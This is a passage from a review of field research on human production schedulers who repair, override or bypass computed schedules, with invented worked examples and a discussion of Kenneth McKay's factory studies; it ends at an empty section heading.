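# Field studies of factory schedulers who work around their scheduling software

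## What factory schedulers do and what scheduling software computes

Production scheduling means deciding which job runs on which machine, and when. In most factories a person does this, with a title such as scheduler, planner or shop supervisor. Since the 1960s, schedulers have increasingly had software that computes a schedule for them. Many change pieces of the computed schedule, replace decisions they dislike, or set it aside and write their own. From the 1980s on, a small group of researchers watched schedulers at work in factories to find out why they do this.

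The factory scheduler's job is about a century old. Until around 1890, foremen ran their own shops. They hired the operators, bought the material and decided what to make next (Herrmann, *Handbook of Production Scheduling*, 2006). Then product ranges widened and factories grew too large for one foreman to keep track of. Around the First World War, the engineer Frederick Taylor proposed a separate planning office, which took scheduling decisions away from the people who did the work. His contemporary Henry Gantt, whose bar charts schedulers still use, warned in 1916 that the most elegant schedule from such an office is useless if the shop ignores it, as he had seen shops do. Nearly a century later, Herrmann's *Perspectives of Taylor, Gantt, and Johnson* (2010) still described manufacturers whose people frequently ignored their plans.

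### Planning, scheduling and dispatching

Planning covers the longest horizon, so a planner still has time to accept or modify demand and to change the factory's staffing and equipment. By the time scheduling starts, most of that is fixed. The scheduler assigns work to machines and times in the near term, and may also decide when to release it to the floor. She can ask for overtime, an extra shift or a rushed delivery, but must mostly work with the material and capacity she has. Dispatching means deciding at the machine which of the waiting jobs to run now, which to run next, and how to recover when something has gone wrong.

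This division comes from Wiers and McKay (2006), who advise researchers in *The human factor in planning and scheduling* to classify people by what they control rather than by job title. A floor supervisor is dispatching when picking the next job from a queue, and planning when allocating people and machines for the longer term. "Scheduler" is therefore best used for whoever decides which work goes on which resource and when.

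Companies often assign planning, scheduling and dispatching to separate official levels, but one person may well do all three. *Integrated decision support for planning, scheduling, and dispatching tasks* (McKay and Wiers, 2003) describes a factory where a single planner covered everything from the day's work to the five-year plan, although standard software assumes separate levels. The terms had never been firmly defined. When McKay and Wiers wrote *Planning, scheduling and dispatching tasks in production control* (2003), they knew of no earlier study that compared all three tasks. The only criterion for distinguishing them had been that planning is "higher" than scheduling, and scheduling higher than dispatching.

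### What goes into a computed schedule

A scheduling program needs a list of jobs and the hours when each machine is available. For each job, it needs a due date, a routing (the required operations, in order, and the machines that can do them) and a processing time for every operation. Setup times and earliest start dates are often included too. The constraints are the rules that no schedule may break. The objective is the quantity to minimize or maximize, such as the total time to finish or the number of late jobs.

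An invented shop with one lathe and one drill shows how these fit together. Three jobs are waiting, and each must be worked on the lathe before the drill.

| Job | Lathe | Drill | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 hours | 2 hours | hour 6 |
| B | 1 hour | 3 hours | hour 9 |
| C | 3 hours | 4 hours | hour 13 |

Suppose the objective is to finish all three jobs as soon as possible. Johnson's rule, from the 1950s, is an exact method for two machines in a row. The scheduler finds the shortest processing time in the table and puts that job as early as possible if it is a lathe time, or as late as possible if it is a drill time, then crosses the job off and repeats. B goes first because it needs only one hour on the lathe, A goes last because it needs only two hours on the drill, and C goes between them. The drill then finishes at hour 10. No order can finish sooner, because the lathe has eight hours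 of work and the last job to leave it still needs at least two hours of drilling.

But A comes off the drill at hour 10, four hours late. If the objective is instead to minimize the worst lateness, the best order is A, B, C. The jobs then finish at hours 6, 9 and 13, all on time, but the shop works three hours longer. Each schedule is optimal for its own objective, and somebody has to choose the objective before the program can compute a schedule.

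Three jobs can run in six different orders and ten jobs in 3,628,800, and differing routings across machines multiply the possibilities further. In the early 1970s, complexity theorists showed that for many scheduling problems, a method that always finds the best schedule in reasonable time is unlikely to exist. Much scheduling software therefore searches only until it finds a good schedule, or applies a simple rule. Boasson (2007), in *Human Aspects of Scheduling*, lists the common rules, including shortest processing time first, earliest due date first, and first in, first out. Each sorts the waiting jobs by a single attribute.

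Whatever the method, the schedule has to be feasible. Wiers and McKay give four basic tests:

1. Machine capability: a machine gets only work it can do, and only as much at once as it can handle. The drill gets drilling, one part at a time.
2. Machine availability: no work goes on a machine during hours when it cannot run.
3. Order of operations: the drilling of job A cannot start until its turning on the lathe is finished.
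4. Release time: no job starts before it is there to be worked on.

A schedule that passes all four is mathematically feasible. It is operationally feasible if the factory can carry it out, which also depends on what the model leaves out.

### The kinds of software

Early production scheduling programs printed dispatch lists. Workers fed in punch cards as they completed operations, and a central computer updated its records. Every day or every shift, the computer produced a list of the jobs waiting at each workstation, sorted by a rule of the kind Boasson describes. A human dispatcher then used the lists to tell each station what to do.

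Material requirements planning (MRP), which spread in the 1970s, works backward from demand. If 100 pumps must ship in week 10 and assembly takes two weeks, 100 housings must be on hand in week 8. If 30 are in stock and the foundry needs three weeks, the program issues an order for 70 housings in week 5. It does this for every part, treating the lead times as fixed. MacCarthy (2006) points out in *Organizational, Systems and Human Issues in Production Planning, Scheduling and Control* that MRP does not address sequencing on the shop floor. A factory could therefore run MRP for years and still have a person work out the order of jobs at each machine by hand.

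The first planning boards were physical objects. One 1960s model, the Planalog, hung on the wall, measured up to six feet wide, and held gauges whose lengths represented task durations. Vertical "fences" kept each task behind the ones it depended on, so moving a fence to show a delay meant moving all the later dependent tasks too. The electronic version came to be known by the German word *Leitstand* (control station). It shows the chart on a screen and adds a database, a routine that generates a schedule, an editor for changing it, and a routine that evaluates the result. Commercial versions were available by about 1991, especially in Germany.

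Advanced planning and scheduling (APS) software adds capacity limits and optimization to factory planning. Companies typically buy it as an add-on to their enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, the company-wide successor to MRP. An optimizer, which may be part of an APS package or a separate program, searches for the schedule that scores best on the stated objective. Herrmann describes one at a can plant with six production lines, each able to make up to a million cans in an eight-hour shift. Switching a line to a different label causes scrap and downtime, so the program looks for the weekly plan that supplies three filling plants at the lowest total cost, a search that takes less than a minute.

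Such installations were not typical. Herrmann cites a 1998 survey of hundreds of manufacturing facilities by LaForge and Craighead, in which only 25 percent of the responding firms used finite scheduling (scheduling that respects actual capacity and the orders already on the floor) for any part of their operations. People typed in all of the data by hand at 21 percent of the firms, and a good deal of it at another 30 percent.

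Even where the software is good, people are involved at three points. Before the computation, somebody sets the objective, the lead times and the safety stocks. Afterwards, somebody may edit the output. At a Japanese steel plant with three converters and five continuous casters, the program's designers let the scheduler modify the schedule at any stage of the computation, and the time needed for a daily schedule still fell from three hours to thirty minutes. Finally, somebody releases the work to the floor and makes sure it gets done. MacCarthy reports a study by Jackson and colleagues (2004) in which schedulers spent little time generating schedules. In most of those cases, a computer system had already produced one, and the scheduler worked on getting it carried out.

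Process plants, highly automated work cells and automated assembly lines are exceptions. Wiers and McKay grant that these have come reasonably close to the old goal of running computed plans without human intervention. Conditions there are stable enough for a plan to remain usable for the period it covers.

### Repair, override and bypass

Return to the lathe and the drill, and suppose the software has computed the order B, C, A, to finish at hour 10.

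A repair changes part of a computed schedule and keeps the rest. For example, the steel bar for job C turns out to be stuck at the supplier until hour 5. The shop can't run the jobs in the computed order, so the scheduler moves job A ahead of C. Job B keeps its place, and the work ends at hour 12.

An override replaces a computed decision that the factory could have carried out. This time the bar is there and the factory could run B, C, A, but A's customer has already had two late deliveries, so the scheduler runs A, B, C and accepts finishing at hour 13.

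In a bypass, the scheduler makes the working schedule outside the software. For example, she writes the day's order on a whiteboard, and the operators follow it regardless of what the program proposes. Wiers and McKay mention a site where the schedulers reportedly began each day by deleting the software's plan and starting again by hand. They count this as total rejection on a scale that measures the quality of a computed plan by the share of it the scheduler accepts.

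The same two researchers separate the reasons for rejecting a plan or a piece of one. Either it cannot happen, or it can happen but would be a poor use of the firm's resources. The distinction is easy to state and hard to recover from records. In the repair and in the override above, a log of completed work would show A running before C, and only somebody who knew about the missing bar could tell the two apart. (A single change can also be both: swapping two jobs that would have run perfectly well, and leaving the rest alone, is a repair and an override at once.)

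Boasson reports that companies that own scheduling software tend to call overriding its recommendations "user non-compliance" and believe it costs them a good deal of money. He cites earlier research by Powell and colleagues for an average rate of 30 to 40 percent, but that research concerns routing and is a weak guide to factories. An analyst at a large company told him the rate was about 10 percent. Boasson leaves open the possibility that non-compliance saves companies from bigger losses.

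### How researchers came to study schedulers

The first field studies each tried to reproduce one scheduler's decisions in a model. In work published in 1962 and 1964, John Dutton simulated scheduling behavior at a box manufacturer. In *Heuristic Scheduling in a Woolen Mill* (1967), Hurst and McNamara compared one planner's schedules with those from a model of his average behavior. They considered that differences could mean either that the model was inadequate or that the planner was inconsistent, and they left out whatever they regarded as subjective in his behavior. In 1971 Dutton and William Starbuck reduced a textile scheduler's estimates of running time on two machines to a pair of equations. The schedulers in these studies worked without a computed plan, and the researchers built their models afterwards.

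Interest then lapsed until the late 1980s. In 1989 Sanderson published a review of 25 years of laboratory and field work on the human role in scheduling. The laboratory studies, as Wiers and McKay summarize her findings, had mostly compared unaided people with scheduling techniques, tried combinations of the two, or tested different displays. Tasks and methods varied so much, and researchers replicated so little, that few results generalized. The work was scattered across journals, and many of the researchers had worked in isolation. Sanderson thought the usual question of whether people or algorithms schedule better was no longer relevant. Their strengths seemed complementary to her, and combining them would require a sound understanding of what human schedulers do.

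Researchers still disagreed about how to get that understanding. Crawford and colleagues argued in 1999 that laboratory tasks fail to convey the uncertainty and constant change of a real factory, and may lead researchers to measure the number of machines when motivation and personal relationships matter more. Boasson answers that if uncertainty affects scheduling so strongly, an experimenter can vary it and measure the effect. Most of the new research was nevertheless done in factories. Kenneth McKay, Vincent Wiers and others used mainly descriptive methods, and much of MacCarthy and Wilson's *Human Performance in Planning and Scheduling* (2001) consists of cases from clothing, steel, machine tools, paper and cars. The spread of software had not made the subject obsolete. In 1997, Wiers and van der Schaaf still called industrial scheduling "primarily a manual task" in *A framework decision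 support in production scheduling tasks*.

Wiers and McKay warn that most field studies from before 1990 observed highly experienced schedulers who had very little decision support. These studies can show how a skilled person builds a schedule, but not how that person would have treated a computed one, because there was seldom one to repair or override. They also can't show what a novice would do.

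## Why a schedule that is correct on paper can fail in the factory

Kenneth McKay published criticism of scheduling theory before the long factory studies for which he is best known. In *Job-Shop Scheduling Theory*, McKay, Safayeni and Buzacott (1988) looked at the open job shop, a factory that makes goods to order and sends each order along its own route through the machines. They argued that the methods of operations research and artificial intelligence often do not apply there because conditions keep changing, and that the theory fits only situations that are "fundamentally static" and behave like the models.

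A scheduling problem is static if the scheduler knows every job at the start and nothing changes until the last job is finished. The lathe and drill example in the previous section was static. If a fourth order had come in at hour 2, the computed sequence might no longer have been the best one.

The evidence in the 1988 article was a preliminary field study, which the three researchers used as an illustration. It shows that a real shop can differ from the models, but not how many shops do. Their claim is about how well models fit shops, not what schedulers do to a computed plan. Researchers had already been discussing a gap between theory and practice since the early 1960s, and Graves (1981) had compared the two in *A Review of Production Scheduling*.

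### Sequencing and scheduling

Wiers and McKay attribute these failures to treating scheduling as sequencing. Since the 1960s, theorists have mostly asked which job to pick next from the queue at a machine. That is the whole problem only if the shop can follow the chosen sequence for long enough, which depends on how soon the shop can rearrange upcoming work without penalty. If it can freely rearrange any work that is at least two days away, for example, its schedule only has to hold for today and tomorrow.

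Some job shops cannot do even that. Wiers and McKay describe places where plans for the immediate future may change every half hour or so, and where they saw the objectives and constraints change almost as fast. Computing a new sequence more often does not solve this, because every change inside the two days may waste time and material.

Aytug, Lawley and colleagues (2003), in *Executing production schedules in the face of uncertainties*, point out that people on the floor use the schedule to put work, tools and operators where they will soon need them. When the schedule changes a lot, they have to retool machines, reassign operators and interrupt work in progress. Customers who planned around the old completion times must also adjust. In parts of the chemical industry, the lost output alone can make such a change too expensive.

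Aytug and colleagues, including McKay, also note that researchers in deterministic scheduling, where all the numbers are treated as known, widely assume that the floor can carry out a schedule exactly as released. Machine failures, bad quality and urgent orders get in the way. The company's incentives can too, if operators do better by departing from the schedule than by following it. Some schedules are never intended for the floor. A planner may compute one only to check that the factory has enough capacity for the month's work, so a shop that runs the jobs in another order isn't rejecting the schedule.

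### Ten assumptions behind the models

Theorists usually state their constraints and objectives. Wiers and McKay list ten other assumptions they found in mathematical formulations, most of them unstated. The broadest is that a small set of facts captures the main characteristics of the problem. Each of the other nine concerns something specific that such a set leaves out. The examples below are invented except where a source is named.

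Four assumptions hold the problem still while the shop works through it:

- The objective stays the same for the whole period of the schedule.
- The constraints that make a schedule feasible stay the same too.
- Routings and processing requirements do not depend on the state of the shop or on other circumstances.
- Operations, routings and quantities do not change in response to what is happening in production.

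A sales manager changes the objective by deciding on Wednesday that one export order now comes before everything else. If inspection rejects 12 housings from a batch of 50 and some of them need regrinding, the batch no longer matches the quantity in the schedule and includes an operation that nobody planned.

Two of the assumptions in scheduling models are about time. The first is that every hour is alike, regardless of the day of the week, shift, holidays or season. The second is that once people have learned a job, a machine or a crew produces at much the same rate throughout. Aytug and colleagues give counterexamples. Operators' performance may be less predictable just before or after a long weekend than in midweek. The same disruption may do more harm on the night shift than during the day, when more support staff and managers are around to deal with it.

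Two more assumptions are that jobs do not harm machines and that a machine's condition does not affect the jobs. But a scheduler might save an abrasive job for the last run before an overhaul to protect the machine, and might keep a delicate job off a press that mechanics repaired that morning in case the press damages it.

The last assumption is that work can be late. A theorist who minimizes the number of late jobs still allows some to be late, so the program may delay one job to keep three others on time. The factory may not have that choice if the customer's assembly line would stop without the delayed part.

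When an assumption fails, someone has to add logic to the program or intervene manually. The more assumptions fail, the harder it is to compute a schedule that the factory can run. Wiers and McKay think that many factories fall far short of meeting the listed assumptions, though they give no count. Adding the missing facts to the software would solve only part of the problem. In a case study that McKay reported in 1992, about 30 percent of the extra information was either hard or illegal to put into a computer.

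### An invented example: three jobs and a late operator

One machine has three jobs waiting. Job A takes 4 hours and is due at hour 4, job B takes 2 hours and is due at hour 6, and job C takes 3 hours and is due at hour 9. The objective is to minimize total tardiness, which is the total number of hours by which jobs finish late, with no credit for finishing early.

The software schedules jobs A, B and C, in that order, to finish at hours 4, 6 and 9, exactly when they are due. But only one operator can run job A, and she does not arrive until hour 3.

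| Situation | Total tardiness, A-B-C | Total tardiness, B-A-C |
|---|---|---|
| As the software has it | 0 hours | 2 hours |
| The operator for A arrives at hour 3 | 9 hours | 4 hours |
| She arrives at hour 3, and A's customer accepts hour 7 | 6 hours | 1 hour |

If the shop keeps to the order A, B, C, the machine stands idle until hour 3 and every job finishes three hours late. The scheduler therefore runs B first. B finishes at hour 2, the machine stands idle for an hour, A runs from hour 3 to hour 7, and C finishes at hour 10. A is three hours late and C is one hour late, and no other order brings the total below 4 hours. An optimizer would have found the same order if someone had entered that A could not start before hour 3. The scheduler would not need to repair the computed schedule if the program held the operators' working hours.

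Then the scheduler phones A's customer, who says that hour 7 is fine. This cuts total tardiness to 1 hour without moving any job. A program that only searched possible sequences could not have done better than 4 hours, the minimum with the original due times. If the operator also agrees to come in at hour 2, A finishes at hour 6 and C at hour 9, and no job is late.

The phone call to the customer changes the problem itself, whereas learning about the operator's arrival adds a constraint that was missing from it. Wiers and McKay count this among the things people do better than scheduling techniques. Schedulers talk to operators about priorities and processing times, negotiate with customers over delays, and press suppliers for missing material. A programmer could let the optimizer move due dates for a penalty, but somebody would still have to know how large the penalty should be, and in this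 case the customer had no answer until the scheduler asked.

The example also shows that measuring whether schedulers improve matters depends on which due times a researcher uses. The customer receives A at hour 7 with or without the phone call, but the researcher will record 4 hours of tardiness against the original due times and 1 hour against the renegotiated ones.

### Adding what the model lacks

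Theorists have a good answer to the late operator, which is to put her in the model. In the standard job-shop formulation, the program chooses a start time for every operation. For each pair of operations that need the same machine, a variable with the value 0 or 1 determines which of them goes first. For jobs A and B above, with start times $s_A$ and $s_B$, the conditions are

$$s_B \ge s_A + 4 - M(1-y)$$

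$$s_A \ge s_B + 2 - My$$

where $M$ is a large number, say 1,000. If $y = 1$, B has to wait until A's four hours are over, and the other condition is so loose that it has no effect. If $y = 0$, A has to wait for B. The operator's late arrival takes one more line, $s_A \ge 3$.

In *Job-Shop Scheduling*, Preston White and Rogers (1990) grant that applying the formal model in industry is "fraught with difficulties", but find the formulation more robust than it looks. It can be extended to include due dates, scheduled maintenance, jobs that become available later, assembly and disassembly, work sent outside the factory, delays in moving material, and some setups whose length depends on the previous job. If the textbook version leaves one of these out, that alone is not a good reason to reject the theory.

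They also found that the standard formulation cannot directly represent operations that run at the same time in a machining cell, because it needs each job's machining operations in one fixed order. It also cannot represent rework if a part may repeat the same loop an unknown number of times. Such rework breaks the assumption that operations and routings don't change with the state of production. The extensions work well for facts that somebody can write down before the work starts.

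Theorists have other methods for dealing with facts that nobody knows in advance, and Aytug and colleagues sort these methods into three families. The simplest is to make no full schedule and let a rule choose a job whenever the machine becomes free. With the late operator, a rule that takes the available job with the earliest due date picks B at hour 0. At hour 2 it picks C, since A still has no operator, and total tardiness comes to 5 hours. Waiting one hour for the operator would have reduced the total to 4, but the rule can choose only from jobs that are already available.

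Robust scheduling prepares for several possible futures. Suppose the scheduler knows only that the operator will arrive either on time or at hour 3. The order A, B, C results in 0 hours of tardiness if the operator is on time and 9 if the operator arrives at hour 3, while B, A, C results in 2 and 4. Guarding against the worst case means choosing B, A, C and accepting two hours of tardiness when the operator is on time. Other researchers in robust scheduling add spare time to the schedule based on past machine failures. According to Aytug and colleagues, this made completion times much more reliable with little loss on the usual measures.

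Predictive-reactive scheduling, the most researched family of methods, computes a full schedule and revises it as events occur. The program may recompute at fixed intervals, after every event, or only after serious ones. If the intervals are long, the schedule can become impossible to run before the next revision. Recomputing after every event causes needless changes, and workers on the floor have to rearrange their work each time.

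All three families help with disruption. Drawing on such work, Pinedo (2016), in the textbook chapter *Modeling and Solving Scheduling Problems in Practice*, advises using simpler rules the more randomness there is in a system. But most of the research that Aytug and colleagues reviewed still treats all time intervals alike. One exception is a rule that McKay and others published in 2000, which accounts for the kind of context that the usual models leave out by scheduling cautiously for a while around a risky event. It brought significant benefits when trouble came and only minor losses when it did not.

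Researchers were deliberately trying to close the gap by 1993, when MacCarthy and Liu published *Addressing the gap in scheduling research*, and it has narrowed since. Romero-Silva, Santos and Hurtado-Hernández (2022), in *A conceptual framework of the applicability of production scheduling*, found that theorists had taken up many more realistic problems after 2000, but that most research and most APS software still dealt with static problems in which every number is known. Far fewer researchers had studied scheduling as continuing work, in which a person watches the floor and adjusts the schedule. The phone call to A's customer is part of that work, but even the review by Aytug and colleagues does not cover it, because they leave the setting of due dates to production planning.

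### Where the order of jobs hardly matters

McKay and his colleagues thought that the models left out much of what makes scheduling hard. Portougal and Robb (2000), by contrast, argued in *Production Scheduling Theory* that scheduling in many factories isn't hard, or needn't be. They classified production by planning level, type, strategy and cycle time (how long a job takes to get through the factory), and concluded that scheduling theory is relevant in few settings.

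Their main point is that if jobs get through the factory in less time than the planning period, the sequence in which they run seldom matters. If the factory had promised all three invented jobs for the end of a 40-hour week, the slowest sequence would finish at hour 12, even with the late operator. All six possible sequences would have zero tardiness, so an optimizer would have nothing to improve.

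Portougal and Robb add that capacity is seldom fixed where cycles are long. Managers often negotiate for enough capacity to make scheduling fairly easy, so the textbook problem of tight capacity never arises. This resembles the scheduler's phone call, but managers do it earlier and for the whole factory. Portougal and Robb argue that better performance measures, better-chosen planning periods and less uncertainty would often help more than a complex model, though they accept that complex models are worthwhile in some cases.

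This argument rests on extensive consulting experience in Australasia, which is a reason to take it seriously but doesn't show how common such factories are. Researchers also disagree about where they are found. Romero-Silva and colleagues read Portougal and Robb as finding scheduling theory more applicable in job shops than in batch production along a line, where short cycles are more common. They contrast this with a 2011 study by Tenhiälä, who argued that job shops may be better served by the simplest rough capacity planning, and that detailed scheduling suits lines and batch processes with a controlled bottleneck.

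Three companies that Romero-Silva and colleagues describe show how much scheduling problems can vary. All three were still considering whether to buy APS software, so they provide no evidence of how schedulers treat its plans. One company made refrigeration equipment. One of its lines made four standard products in a constant cycle, so nobody needed to schedule it. On the other line, every order was unique, and two workers could share some assembly operations, which traditional models do not normally allow for.

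At a furnace-brick maker with five presses, changeovers took longer the more a batch differed from the previous one in size or material, so a poor sequence could use up hours of pressing time. Demand was fairly predictable, and rescheduling once a day was enough to deal with breakdowns and rush orders. Romero-Silva and colleagues therefore judged that a computed schedule would suit the plant well.

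The third company made pumps, and its orders changed constantly. Its managers wanted an APS to replace the spreadsheet in which the scheduler assigned workers. Romero-Silva and colleagues thought a simple rule such as shortest processing time first would be enough, because the plant had spare capacity. With spare capacity, few jobs wait at a machine, so there is little to gain from choosing well among them. In the simplest model from queueing theory, with one machine and random arrivals and processing times, the average number of jobs at the machine is $u/(1-u)$, where $u$ is the share of the time that the machine is busy. That makes 3 jobs at 75 percent and 19 at 95 percent. Romero-Silva and colleagues did not measure performance at any of the companies, so their advice to the pump maker remains untested.

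## Long observation inside factories: Kenneth McKay's studies

For his 1992 doctoral thesis, Kenneth McKay carried out two six-month field studies of how factory schedulers make decisions. He wanted to know how well hierarchical production planning copes with uncertainty. In that approach, each level of planning sets limits for the one below. Head office might fix the month's output, the plant's planner might divide it into weeks, and the scheduler would assign each week's jobs to machines. If something happens on the factory floor that the upper levels have not allowed for, the scheduler has to deal with it.

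One of the factories made printed circuit boards. *‘Common sense’ realities of planning and scheduling in printed circuit board production* (McKay, Safayeni and Buzacott, 1995) compares the factory's formal scheduling practices with what people did informally. Most other field researchers have spent much less time on site, often only a week or two at each factory.

Because the two studies did not test scheduling software, the decisions they recorded are best read as those of a person building and repairing a schedule himself, not as overrides or repairs to a computed plan. Wiers and McKay's summary of the studies mentions no program that proposed a schedule for the scheduler to accept or change, and in 1995 McKay and colleagues were still discussing whether a program could apply the scheduler's methods at all.

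### What McKay counted

McKay analyzed the scheduler's task by working out what the scheduler controlled, when he controlled it, and what feedback he used to stay in control. At one factory, McKay also recorded and encoded about 250 non-routine decisions. He left out those in which the right material, job, machine and time obviously went together.

The thesis also reports that about 10 percent of all the scheduler's scheduling decisions were exceptions. Wiers and McKay report this rate separately from the count of 250 exceptions and do not say that the two numbers refer to the same decisions. If they do, the scheduler made about 2,500 decisions, or about 19 per working day over six months. The rate also depends on what counts as one decision. If a scheduler sequences twenty ordinary jobs at once, an observer could count that as one routine decision or as twenty.

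Most exceptions began with events the scheduler regarded as routine, such as a machine failing or the shop making the wrong parts. But the solution, meaning the order of work he ended up with, differed almost every time. A log of causes would list two press breakdowns identically, but one on a quiet Tuesday may need only a mechanic, while one on a full Thursday may force the scheduler to rearrange half the shop.

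Wiers and McKay relate this to a model of human reasoning by the psychologist James Reason. In this model, people carry out practiced actions almost automatically and check now and then that all is well. If something looks wrong, they search for an if-then rule that fits. They work out the causes and devise a new solution only if no rule fits, and they can then store that solution as another rule.

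If the model is right, the share of exceptions depends on the scheduler as well as the factory, and the 10 percent is the rate for one person with a particular amount of experience. A newcomer with few rules would run into exceptions all day, and even a veteran would run into more after the company introduced a new product.

### Enriched data

McKay called the information that schedulers use, but that manufacturing information systems do not normally hold, enriched data. The scheduler he studied drew on a wide range of it:

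- People: the skill, motivation and absences of operators, and similar knowledge of foremen, engineers, salesmen, suppliers and truckers.
- The organization: its goals and procedures, but also its politics and gossip.
- Machines and tools: their age, their state of maintenance and how sensitive they are.
- Jobs and materials: how stable a design is, and how risky the work is.

He mixed these with ordinary data such as due dates, routings and batch sizes. He also checked what people told him, added to it and condensed it, and one piece of news often led him to look for more. Much of his work was gathering information and passing it on.

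Wiers and McKay compare such information with the contents of a database by asking whether it is complete, ambiguous, accurate, or recorded at all. They say no company could practically keep some of it in its system, such as the weather at a border crossing or the health of a worker after a night of partying. Other enriched data, such as a machine's history of trouble, could go into additional rules.

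The figure of about 30 percent in the previous section is a share of the data that the scheduler used to make up for differences between a scheduling model and the factory. This implies that most of that data could go into a computer. The percentage refers to pieces of information, and one missing piece may affect a single job or a whole week's work, so it is not an error rate for scheduling software.

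Two of the thesis's examples show what the 30 percent contained. In the first, the scheduler forced a job into a specific place because of a crew's attitude during training. The crew's attitude mattered for that one job, on one shift of one day, and for no other decision in the period that the schedule covered.

Wiers and McKay grant that an analyst can always say afterwards that somebody could have programmed this. The code would be as short as the line for the late operator in the previous section, but it is hard to know in advance that this fact will matter. To have the fact on hand, the company would have to record the attitude of every crew in every training session, and almost none of those records would ever affect a schedule.

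Van der Krogt, Little and Simonis (2009), in *Scheduling in the Real World*, describe the same difficulty from the perspective of people who build scheduling systems for companies. Users often forget to mention a constraint until an early version of the program produces a schedule that breaks it, so asking a scheduler to list everything he knows is not enough. The three also note that human schedulers recognize wrong or missing entries in the order system and make up for them, which a program cannot do.

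In the other example, the scheduler wanted to keep a worker with an alcohol problem away from any critical job. A programmer could easily rule out the assignment with a single constraint, but Wiers and McKay expect that such an entry could cause personnel problems and lawsuits.

Keeping the information out of the computer leaves the ethical question open. The scheduler is acting on a belief about a colleague's health that may come from gossip. The worker could lose the important jobs without being told why, and so have no chance to object. If the worker recovers, nothing obliges the scheduler to notice. A written record would let somebody check the claim, but it would also expose private medical information to everyone with access to the database, possibly for years.

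A neutral entry such as "not for critical jobs" would keep the judgment but hide the reason for it, and a later reader might take it for a statement about skill. The scheduler has a legitimate interest in getting critical work done properly, and his workaround protects that work, but it doesn't help the worker. The case has wider relevance, since van der Krogt and colleagues give preferences based on workers' apparent reliability as an example of the practical constraints that scheduling researchers overlook.

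### More than a hundred ways to prepare for trouble

The scheduler at the circuit board factory used more than 100 rules of thumb to anticipate problems and take precautions. According to Aytug and colleagues, a major part of his sequencing served to limit the damage from future events that he thought highly probable. After a breakdown of the wave-soldering machine, which passes boards over molten solder to fix their components in place, he had to judge whether the technician had really repaired it. He also took account of events further off, such as a machine upgrade planned for the following month.

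In an invented case of the first sort, two batches of boards need the soldering machine for two hours each. One is for a customer who expects it at hour 6, and the other is for stock. The rule "earliest due date first" puts the customer's boards first. But a technician repaired the machine last night, and if the repair is bad, the machine will ruin the first batch that goes through. So the scheduler runs the stock boards first.

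| Order | If the repair is good | If the repair is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's boards first | Customer's boards ready at hour 2 | The shop loses the customer's boards |
| Stock boards first | Customer's boards ready at hour 4 | The shop loses the stock boards and still has the customer's |

An optimizer that minimizes tardiness and assumes the repair worked would score the two orders equally, because the customer's boards are on time in both. An optimizer that also rewards finishing important work early would choose the first. Aytug and colleagues describe the scheduler's habit as accepting a worse schedule in the short term for better performance across the factory. The habit helps only if problems occur often enough. In a shop with excellent technicians, a scheduler who distrusted every repair would keep delaying his customers' work without any benefit.

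Planners also identified periods when the factory would be very busy and so would have few ways to recover from a mishap. They moved optional but risky activities out of those periods and scheduled high-risk work for quieter ones. If critical work had to run in a busy period, they prepared backup plans and sometimes began carrying them out just in case.

They also assigned work to the least versatile machines first and kept the most versatile ones free for as long as possible. When something broke down, the scheduler could then move the work to a versatile machine without disturbing the rest of the factory. This may leave an expensive machine idle, and if managers judge a scheduler by how busy the machines are, he has a reason to fill it. MacCarthy lists the effect of performance criteria on the scheduler's behavior among the interesting findings of the 1995 study.

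A program could apply some of these rules. To follow "Keep the versatile press free in busy weeks", it would need only a forecast of the load and a list of what each press can do. "Run something cheap first if you doubt the repair" depends on a doubt that the scheduler gets from talking to the technician or remembering the last repair. MacCarthy reports that the decisions were hard to automate because the environment was so unstable. McKay and colleagues use "instability" for the state of a factory facing any change, expected or not, from a new policy to a failed machine. A fixed set of rules would need revising whenever such a change made one of them wrong.

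Wiers and McKay quote Coburn, who in about 1918 already wanted the "schedule man" to have the imagination to foresee trouble in his charts and the perseverance to keep after department heads until they acted. Aytug and colleagues say only that some planners and schedulers reason this way and others do not, so how common such foresight is today remains an open question.

### Changing capacity, demand and machines

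The scheduler at the circuit board factory tried to influence how much capacity there was and how it was allocated, how much customers demanded, and the technical characteristics of the machines, for example to minimize set-ups. Theorists would normally treat all of these as fixed before scheduling starts.

A set-up is the work of preparing a machine for a different product. Suppose the set-up between products P and Q takes 40 minutes, and the day's orders alternate between the two. A sequencing program would save time by grouping the orders by product, but some would finish late as a result. If the scheduler can instead persuade an engineer to make a fixture that holds both products, the set-up may fall to five minutes, and the orders can run in the sequence customers want. Like the phone call to the customer in the previous section, the fixture changes the scheduling problem itself.

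Wiers and McKay describe a more drastic case from the field studies. A scheduler assigned a job to a machine that was already running another job and that, according to the database, could not do the new one. The machine had two stages, normally bolted and welded together, and the running job used only one of them, so with a little work the machine became two. There was no time to change the database, and the scheduler wanted the assignment and the paperwork for the floor immediately.

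A program that enforced its constraints would have rejected this schedule for two reasons, although the factory could carry it out. Usually, the problem with a computed schedule is that the factory cannot carry it out. Wiers and McKay conclude that schedulers in such factories need software that lets them "lie to the computer", and they later built that ability into the custom program used in a nine-year study.

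### Four schedules at once

The same scheduler at the circuit board factory worked with several schedules at a time. Wiers and McKay distinguish a political schedule "for the world to see", a realistic one, an idealistic one, and an optimistic one that he passed on to the production line by word of mouth.

Suppose a customer has ordered 400 boards for Friday. The political schedule shows 400 boards on Friday because the sales department promised them. The scheduler's realistic schedule has 300 boards on Friday and 100 on Monday. He tells the line that he is counting on 350 by Friday, hoping people will aim for that. His idealistic schedule, which he would run if the missing components had arrived on time, has all 400 finished on Thursday.

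If the line completes 320 boards by Friday, production is 80 boards short of the political schedule, 30 short of the optimistic one and 20 ahead of the realistic one. A researcher who measures how closely the floor follows the plan will get a different result from each schedule, and the optimistic one may not exist on paper. Aytug and colleagues warn that it is not unusual for a plan to be political, neither feasible nor reasonable, and that nobody should use such a plan to judge performance.

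MacCarthy interprets the multiple schedules as something political reality required of the scheduler. He had to answer to people who wanted different things, but keeping the versions separate also gave him some control over what each of them knew. Van der Krogt and his coauthors describe a company that handled the same conflict more openly. People brought different versions of the schedule to the daily production meeting, compared them using the scheduling software, and agreed on a compromise.

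Wiers and McKay report seeing multiple schedules in every factory they have been involved in. They do not say how many factories that was, and they were more likely to find multiple schedules because they already knew what to look for. Even so, a visitor who asks to see "the schedule" may be shown only one of several.

### The seven steps of a scheduler's day

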